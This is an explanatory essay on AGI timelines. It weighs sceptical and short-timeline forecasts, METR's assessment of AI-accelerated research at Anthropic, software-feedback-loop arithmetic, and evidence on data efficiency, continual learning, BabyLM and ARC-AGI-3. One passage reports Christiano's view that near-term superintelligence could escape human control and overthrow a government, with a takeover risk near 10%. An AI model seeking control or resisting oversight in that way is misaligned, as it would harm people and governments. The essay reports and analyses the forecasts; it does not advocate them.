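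In the keynote, Narayanan gives another reason to think that humanlike AI is "a very long way" off. People working on a hard problem gradually find better ways to picture it, and after a night's sleep they can be more able to solve it. He says that today's systems can't do this, and that research on continual learning, or learning while a system is in use, has mostly tried to stop systems from forgetting. He connects this to creativity, and thought language models were far from having the flashes of insight that link distant fields, apart from a few possible exceptions in mathematics. Two months later OpenAI disclosed its proposed Navier–Stokes proof, which would be a much bigger exception if it holds up. Narayanan calls his explanations hypotheses that still need testing.

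He and Kapoor also accept that their whole view might be wrong, and write that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. They don't expect self-improvement to remove the limits outside the laboratory. A medicine that AI designs quickly would still need clinical trials, which can take ten to fifteen years. But trials limit how soon patients get the medicine, and have no obvious bearing on how soon a machine can learn chemistry.

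### The obstacles that forecasters name

Two forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel suggest where its experts see the difficulty in reaching AGI. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The panel's median year for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050. So the experts expected about twenty years to pass between AI that can do a full day's programming and AI that can do nearly all non-physical work. This suggests they think most of the remaining obstacles lie outside programming, or that working for weeks will be much harder for AI than working for a day. In spring 2026 the institute asked the panel directly what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its published highlights don't list the answers.

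The institute collected fuller written reasons in its 2022 tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Among other things, they forecast when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn a difficult Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts.

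According to Hadshar's summary, several teams doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to reach AGI. Some thought that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was a dead end and that researchers would need a fundamental breakthrough. Others thought researchers would first have to understand human mental processes much better. One team said a war might halt progress, but an arms race might speed it up. Another traced the disagreement among its members to how far back they looked. Those who expected AGI soon were projecting from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those who expected it late pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had failed to allow for the difficulties.

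The tournament's forecasters last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their doubts about deep learning therefore concerned the systems of that time, and some of the abilities in the question look much closer now.

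## The case that it will take only a few years

The best-known argument for short timelines accepts much of what sceptics say about learning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, agrees that today's systems use data inefficiently. But he expects AI to solve that problem itself, soon after it takes over the work of AI research. In outline, the argument he gave Patel in November 2026 runs:

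1. AI already does much of the work of AI research.
2. The leading companies will soon automate the rest, slightly more likely than not in 2027.
3. With AIs doing the research, progress speeds up, probably by a lot.
4. The AIs then quickly remove their own remaining weaknesses, including their need for so much data.

In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said he expected AI research to be automated first, and the automated researchers to then make the discoveries that lead to AI that learns on the job from as little data as people do. He thinks companies are trying to automate their own research before other fields such as law, so most people would still be working much as they do today when superintelligence arrived.

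If he is right, the slow adoption that Narayanan describes is a poor guide to the date, and AI itself can work on developing the missing abilities that Besiroglu counted. The timing then depends mostly on whether AI can do that work before it can learn as people do.

### How much of the research AI already does

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution, and the figure may be too high.

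AI's share of the work is also different from how much it speeds up research. If AI did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would take 74% as long, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people have to spend time checking Claude's work.

Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) cites figures published by OpenAI on its own researchers. The tenth who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. These figures measure how much they used the agents, but not how much the research improved.

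The most important evidence comes from outside the companies. From August to October 2026, a team from METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The team was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

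Outsiders can't check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in appearing to make fast progress. METR took no payment, but it had to work from data that Anthropic supplied.

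The main estimate also depends on how one analyses the scores. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

### What a doubled pace would imply

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast used biology to estimate the computation needed, now works at METR, though she took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Her reasoning has three stages:

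1. AI improves through better methods and through more computing power for training. If the computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for doubt about how much AI contributed, she uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doing ten times as much work with the same computers raises the pace by only the square root of ten, or about 3.2. So methods improving 2 to 3 times as fast would require 4 to 9 times as much work.
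3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. To keep up the new pace after several months, researchers may need to be working about ten times as fast.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that the company's internal models make them about twelve times as productive, which fits a timeline of only a few years, but other estimates are far lower. In August, Kokotajlo's group cited a METR experiment published in February, in which AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought those numbers were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo himself estimated a factor of two for programming in August. AI may have improved enormously between these estimates and the one from Anthropic's staff, or the staff may be overrating it.

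Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the starting number. If better methods and more computing power used to contribute equally to progress, an overall pace of 1.4 times the old one would mean that methods were improving 1.8 times as fast. The same reasoning would then require only about three times as much research work at the start. That would still be a large effect, but much less like AI taking over the research.

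### How Kokotajlo's dates have moved

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for AGI was 2028 at the time, but by the end of 2025 he was saying "around 2030".

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as they had predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the step from automated programming to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. With more data, they later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

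He moved his dates earlier again during 2026. The group forecasts two milestones on the way to superintelligence. An "automated coder" exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| When Kokotajlo gave it | Milestone | Median |
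|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Some time in 2027 |

The spring revision came partly from new measurements and partly from judgement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of programming tasks AI can complete had been doubling faster than they thought. Kokotajlo changed his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of a person's work to one, because a new version of Claude had impressed him. At his new doubling time, this second change alone brings the date forward by about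 six months.

By August the group preferred another method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple version. Kokotajlo assumed that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a gain of one times their unaided speed, and that this gain was doubling every five months. To match an automated coder, AI would have to make them twenty times as fast, a gain of nineteen. That takes a little over four doublings, which leads to May 2028. His overall forecast put the automated coder six months sooner than that.

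His colleagues were much less sure. Eli Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029. Three months later, after METR's assessment, everyone in the group thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster.

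That is a very large change for one heavily redacted assessment, even if it wasn't the only reason. The group calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of its model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The model may have been wrong, as the group concludes, but a result that surprising can also be a sign that the measurement is too high, and METR's lower estimates are consistent with that.

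The group also estimated the date in several other ways, and most of the results fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because several of the methods use figures from Anthropic or its staff. Barnett's question to Erdil about repeated revisions in one direction also applies to Kokotajlo's revisions during 2026, though Kokotajlo had previously moved his estimate later, which shows that he can revise in both directions.

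### Other forecasts from November 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training AI on people's judgements of its answers. He leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave "something like maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He meant systems that are much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling, and he worried that they could overthrow a government. He put the risk of AI taking over within a year closer to 10% than 1%.

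Earlier in 2026, Patel had thought that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. He had spent a year and a half arguing that poor learning made AI less useful than people would expect from its test scores. In November he wrote that he now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

| Forecaster | What is being forecast | Odds or date |
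|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Above 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, if development doesn't slow | About one in three |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Mowshowitz | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Erdil | A runaway software feedback loop within three years | 10% to 20% |

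The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose forecast is in the table, thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he also writes that many people who changed their minds after METR's assessment should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described much the same thing.

These forecasts are far earlier than the LEAP panel's median of about 2050. But the panel answered in the spring, before any of this evidence appeared, and several of the forecasters above also expected a longer wait then.

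### The software feedback loop

Erdil told Patel that his main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano is about the software feedback loop. Suppose AIs do all of an AI company's research on a fixed stock of computers. When they find better methods, the same computers can run more or better AI researchers, which make the next improvements sooner. But later improvements are usually harder to find. Progress speeds up if the first effect outweighs the second.

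Forecasters measure the balance with a number called *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, the total has to quadruple for efficiency to double once. The effect on speed follows in three steps:

1. To double efficiency, the total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). So each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
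2. After each doubling, the same computers do research twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

With *r* = 2, the work grows by a factor of 1.41 while the speed doubles, so each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. With *r* = 0.5, the work grows by a factor of four, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings, which would make software about a thousand times as efficient, would take if the first takes six months.

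| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 512 years |

For any *r* above 1, the formula leads to infinitely many doublings in a finite time. Real software can't improve forever, so *r* would have to fall as the software approached the best possible design. The loop would then slow down, but it might produce years' worth of progress first.

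Researchers at Epoch AI estimated *r* from the history of particular kinds of software, and got about 1.4 for image recognition and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought. They conclude that once AI has automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years'.

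Their range runs from a loop that quickly dies out to one that accelerates sharply. If the probability is spread evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that *r* exceeds 1 is about 58%. Nobody can observe research effort directly, so estimates rely on substitutes such as the number of researchers. The history of chess programs may also be a poor guide to language models. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper worried that its formal presentation would make such crude estimates look like real evidence about how fast AI will improve. The table supports this worry, because lowering *r* from 1.2 to 0.8, a change well within the uncertainty, raises the result from three years to twelve.

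### Experiments and human bottlenecks

The formula assumes that twice as many AI researchers make discoveries twice as fast. But they also need computers to test their ideas, and in this scenario the number of computers is fixed. If research work and computing power matter equally, as in Cotra's simple model, doubling the work makes research only 1.41 times as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so *r* has to exceed 2 for progress to speed up. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the one before. But some estimates of *r* already allow for scarce computing power, and applying this correction to them would count the shortage twice.

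People who expect short timelines reply that more efficient software can also make experiments need less computing power, and that better researchers waste fewer experiments. Kokotajlo's group gives a lot of weight to skill at choosing what to try, which it calls research taste. Companies are also still buying computers. Even if the software loop can't keep accelerating by itself, AI researchers could still greatly speed up progress. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

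John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a different bottleneck. In September 2026, Patel asked him and two other researchers what the most likely technical reason would be if the world had no superintelligence in 2036 (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Schulman said that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but work then gets stuck wherever the model's judgement is weaker or it can't check its own work well enough. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person a hundred times as productive. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study with a similar result, in which programmers using AI agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

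Complete automation would remove the wait for human reviewers, but AI would then have to do the reviewing, which Schulman thinks it does badly. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that progress there is accelerating despite the human bottleneck, but they don't show that AI could manage without human judgement.

### Whether AI can judge its own research

AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and critics doubt that AI research is such a task. One critic, Cindy Wu, replied to Patel's essay that much of the work of building AGI is turning vague aims into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the field already has good measures. The simplest is how well a network predicts text it wasn't trained on. Others could be how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether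 an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

He also thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI has become good at. He agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that there is little evidence of AI asking deep new questions, but notes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours without that ability. AI companies mainly want methods that work, rather than the new concepts and understanding that mathematicians want. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. The researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already found its main component, attention. An AI that could keep testing combinations of known ideas might have found the design sooner.

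The ideas worth combining are easy to see in hindsight, though. A researcher in 2015 would also have had many combinations that led nowhere, and testing each one takes computing power. The example supports Patel only if AI can choose combinations well or test them with little computing power.

Data may be a harder problem. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs. Patel thinks this is good news for automation, because most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without being experts in any other field. But later training also depends on practice tasks. invertedpassion describes a $10 billion industry that hires specialists to design these tasks, including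 specialists in cross-border company buyouts. AI agents can help interview the specialists and build the tasks, but the knowledge still comes from people.

### From faster research to humanlike learning

Patel accepts that existing AI is worse than people at almost everything. For example, he says GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't edit his videos. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3, released in 2020, and GPT-6. He thinks this would improve AI generally, because new learning methods tend to work across many kinds of task. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and it later proved good at generating images.

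But efficiency in the feedback loop mostly means getting the same results from less computation. Kokotajlo's last step requires AI to learn from less experience, which is a different kind of improvement. A system could need a thousand times less computation to train and still have to read more than any person could in many lifetimes. The human brain shows that better learning is possible, and automated researchers could measure their progress with a test such as mastering an unfamiliar game. But neither would show them how to achieve it or how many new ideas it will take.

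The other two researchers who spoke to Patel with Schulman described this kind of difficulty. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, described a future he considers unlikely, in which AI excels at whatever people turn into a test but never generalises well enough to cope with the rest of the world, and continual learning remains unsolved. Charlie O'Neill, of the AI company Baseten, said the outcome depends on how far current methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip.

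Kokotajlo expects the need for so much data to "melt away relatively quickly" once progress speeds up. Erdil doesn't rule out the loop, but thinks there isn't enough evidence to make it likely within three years.

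## Whether present systems learn as people do

Kokotajlo's forecast depends on AI overcoming its need for enormous amounts of data, and Narayanan thinks machines that learn while in use are still a long way off. Both claims concern the gap between present systems and human learning, which is wider for some parts of learning than for others. By late 2026 the best systems could work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people. But they had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and their networks still did not change after a month of work.

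### Learning from little data

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies showing that children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4 language models on 32 to 33 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and 33 trillion tokens come to roughly 25 trillion English words, or half a million times what a five-year-old has heard.

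The size of the gap depends on the people and models one compares. Frank (2023) put it at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 for models such as GPT-3. In his June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. He arrives at a factor of nearly a million, though DeepSeek's figure would give about 165,000. A child in a home with little talk may hear only five million words by the age of five, and can still follow spoken instructions for an unfamiliar task.

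The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests what a language model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Competitors train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and in most cases may go through the text up to ten times. The organisers added the limit on repetition in 2025, partly because children don't experience the same input hundreds of times. They also supply text that includes speech to children, everyday dialogue, film subtitles and children's stories.

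The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50%. The best BabyLM model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled answers reach 96%.

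The models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists consider most revealing. To turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first would produce "is the man who tall is happy?" Small models hardly beat chance at forming questions, and in one set of experiments, increasing the training text from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help.

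Bazin and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from making the training text more like a child's experience. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin's team concludes that children and these models learn by different computations. Pictures and feedback from a teacher have not helped much so far either. Choshen and colleagues report that none of the models trained with images beat the organisers' own models, and none of those trained with a teacher beat the text-only entries.

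Progress has been slow. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best new model in the 100-million-word track averaged 39.0 across the tests, while a version of the previous year's winner averaged 43.5. New models did beat the old ones in the 10-million-word track. The highest score in that track on 8 September 2026 was 42.25, on a different set of tests. The model, which led the best outside entry by less than half a point, came from a team at Zhejiang University. The team used an AI system called Qiushi Engine to read the literature, devise methods and run the experiments (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*). This is a small example of AI working on its own learning problem, as Kokotajlo expects.

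BabyLM results probably understate how well models can learn from limited text. Most entries are small networks from academic teams, and the richest companies have had little reason to train on less text while the internet could supply more.

### Evolution, the senses and practice

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the difference in how much data people and deep learning systems need comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles. But the teenager has already spent sixteen years or more learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do.

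The post cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues that shows how much people rely on such knowledge. They altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise its objects by sight. Players took under two minutes to finish the original game but more than twenty to finish the altered one, which they explored almost at random. A learning program that had never used those visual cues was mostly unaffected.

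Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views the post discusses, replied that prior experience can't be the whole explanation. Engineers could in principle give a general learning program the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, with books and videos, and then thirty hours in a real car. He argued that no existing program would then be able to drive like a person, because otherwise somebody would already have built a self-driving car that way. The post's author agreed that a few ideas are missing, but also blamed the size of the computer in the car. The largest network that Tesla's current hardware can hold is more than a thousand times smaller than the brain, counting each connection in the brain as one weight.

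Evolution might also explain why people need less data than AI models do. Patel objects that the human genome is far too small to contain anything like a trained network. He thinks evolution gave people a good learning method and good goals, but that they still do the learning during their lives. He adds that evolution can't explain why a model still needs so much data to learn a new skill after its basic training. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts to provide examples for a single skill.

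Children also see and touch the world. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes had sent the brain about 57 times as much data as there was in the text used to train a large language model:

2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes a second × 16,000 waking hours ≈ 1.15 million gigabytes

The LessWrong post corrects this using laboratory measurements, which suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second rather than 80. It also accounts for the overlap in what the two eyes see and for today's larger collections of text. On these figures, a twelve-year-old has received about 15 times as much visual information as a leading model has received from text.

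Patel, Byrnes and Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, all point out that people born blind don't learn much worse than sighted people, except where a task depends on sight. This is strong evidence that the amount of visual data people take in doesn't explain why they learn so well. It doesn't show that physical experience is unimportant, since blind children still touch things, move around and find out what their actions do.

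Imagined practice might also reduce the need for real experience. EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, builds an internal model of a video game, uses it to plan ahead and repeatedly replays past experience. After about two hours of real play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15. But in Private Eye, which requires long exploration for rare rewards, it scored 100 points, while the human score was about 70,000. Byrnes argues that people can't be replaying experience on anything like the same scale, because someone absorbed in a memory isn't paying attention to new experience.

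Brain size is the most mathematical of the explanations. The brain has about 150 trillion connections, perhaps fifteen times as many as the largest language models have weights, and larger networks need less data to reach the same level. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula to a model's errors in predicting text:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is error that no model can remove. *A* and *B* are constants. Patel uses the formula to ask how much data an infinitely large network would save:

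1. When developers divide a fixed amount of computation between size and data in the best way, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term.
2. An infinite network would remove the size term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without increasing the total error.
3. The amount of text could then fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

So size could explain roughly a tenfold difference, but the gap is many thousandfold. The saving would be larger for models trained on more text than is ideal for their size, as many are. The formula describes one kind of network trained in one way, and Patel concludes that people must be on a different curve.

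The LessWrong post's case is strongest against the most dramatic comparisons, such as the one between a teenager and a self-driving car. It is weaker on language, where models in BabyLM get about as many words as people do and still fall short. The author expects known methods to close most of the remaining gap by using more computation for each example. If that is right, the obstacles are cost and engineering, and the gap gives little support to a forecast of many decades.

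### Learning on the job and remembering

A person who starts a new job gets better at it over months. A present-day AI system has three ways to retain something new:

| Where the information is | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, the text in front of the model | Until the session ends or the space runs out | Limited room, and the network itself learns nothing |
| In notes saved to files | As long as someone keeps the files | The model has to write down what matters and find it again |
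| In the network's weights | Until later training changes them | Training can damage older skills |

DeepSeek's V4 models can now take in prompts of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person would need about nine working weeks to hear and read that much. But the ability to learn from a prompt seems to require a lot of training data. Charpentier and colleagues cite research showing that the mechanism behind this ability develops only after a network has seen 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more than a child hears.

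Patel's best-known argument about continual learning is in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools from language models to help produce his podcast. The models did many of the tasks passably, but he couldn't coach them as he would an employee. He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student tries once and leaves, and the next reads your notes on what went wrong before playing for the first time. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes were.

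He concluded that such systems would struggle to replace office workers, whose value comes largely from learning about their employer and correcting their own mistakes. He expected that if AI progress stopped that summer, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does in any kind of office work.

Updating a network's weights to teach it a new task can damage its old skills, because the same weights store many skills. An algorithm adjusts them to reduce errors on the new task, and the new examples contain no information about which settings the old tasks depend on. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then trained it to add two. It quickly lost the ability to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The simplest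 remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which is slow and expensive if a model has to learn something every day for each of millions of users.

Repeated training can also make a network worse at learning anything new. In a study published in Nature in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained a network on thousands of image-sorting tasks, one after another. Its accuracy on a new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the two-thousandth, about the same as that of a far simpler program without any hidden layers. Continually resetting a few of the network's least-used units largely prevented the decline.

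There are promising ways to limit forgetting. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta added a large bank of memory slots to a language model and updated only the slots most specific to each new fact. Learning facts this way reduced the model's score on older trivia questions by 11%, compared with 89% for ordinary training and 71% for a popular method that trains a small add-on to the network. But isolated facts are much easier to store than the judgement someone develops in a job.

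Yang and colleagues tried something similar with their BabyLM model in 2026. They hid more of the nearby clues in the training text, so the model had to use information from further back, and penalised changes to its predictions on ordinary text. The resulting model did better than one that simply continued training, and the overall score rose from 42.02 to 42.25. They also observed that a model could regain its performance on familiar examples and still be unable to apply the same skill to new ones, so a test that only uses familiar examples can miss some of what the model has lost.

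Another approach is to train a network in advance so that it can usefully update itself while reading. The LessWrong post describes a 2025 method by Tandon and colleagues that does this, with an effect similar to learning from the prompt. The post predicts that true continual learning will need both a way to move information from the prompt into the weights and an internal model of the world to practise in.

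### Exploring an unfamiliar setting

François Chollet, an AI researcher who helped found the ARC Prize organisation, has argued since 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how many it already has. His tests try to measure that efficiency. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. The games require no language or specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

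The test also counts actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation had about 500 members of the public play before the launch. The human standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A program that tries everything until something works would therefore do badly, even if it eventually finished.

Scores rose very quickly in 2026:

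| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | No score |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | No score |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | No score |

The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, and Mowshowitz reported the November scores in two newsletters, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

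The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for basing its announcement on the higher figure. A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers.

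The criticism is fair if the aim is to compare companies' models under equal conditions. For comparing models with people, though, the adapted setup is arguably more natural, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The adapted setup also raised scores far more than extra reasoning did. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup, depending on how much it could reason, but at least 96.7% on the adapted one, even at the lowest reasoning setting.

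Other models show the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game where no leading model had passed the first level on the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a rise from 30.16% to 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, though Strands makes the software that produced the higher score. So forgetting caused a large part of the earlier failure, and better handling of text fixed it without any change to the networks.

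On the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency, and acknowledged that Astra had passed the human level on its measure. But the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or around $340 each, while ARC Prize paid people less than $18 for each game they completed.

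ARC Prize, in an analysis that Chollet reviewed, calls Astra a major advance but doesn't claim that it is AGI. The organisation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, so a near-perfect score shows only part of that ability. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended invention and of AI's ability to improve itself.

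Astra matched people's efficiency within a game, over hundreds of moves. Under Chollet's definition, the remaining question is whether AI can do the same for a skill that takes months to learn, such as nursing or running a small business, and nobody has shown that it can.

### Concepts that transfer

A child who learns that a tapir is an animal will assume that it eats and breathes. COMPS, one of the BabyLM tests, checks whether a language model can make this kind of inference. It uses an invented word to introduce a new thing as a kind of something familiar, and the model must assign a higher probability to the sentence that gives the new thing the right properties. In *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), two small models trained on 10 million words scored 51.0% and 51.8%, while guessing would score 50%.

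Small models also do poorly at tracking changes. For example, if a text says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, the model should give the box as the key's location. BabyLM's test of this skill offers five possible answers, so guessing would give a score of 20%. The ten leading models that Yang and colleagues compared scored between about 17% and 29%.

Models also learn words in a different order from children. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports no reliable match with children's order for one of its models. For a standard network, it reports a correlation of about −0.12, meaning the network tended weakly to learn later the words that children learn earlier. This difference is weaker evidence, because a system could form good concepts in a different order.

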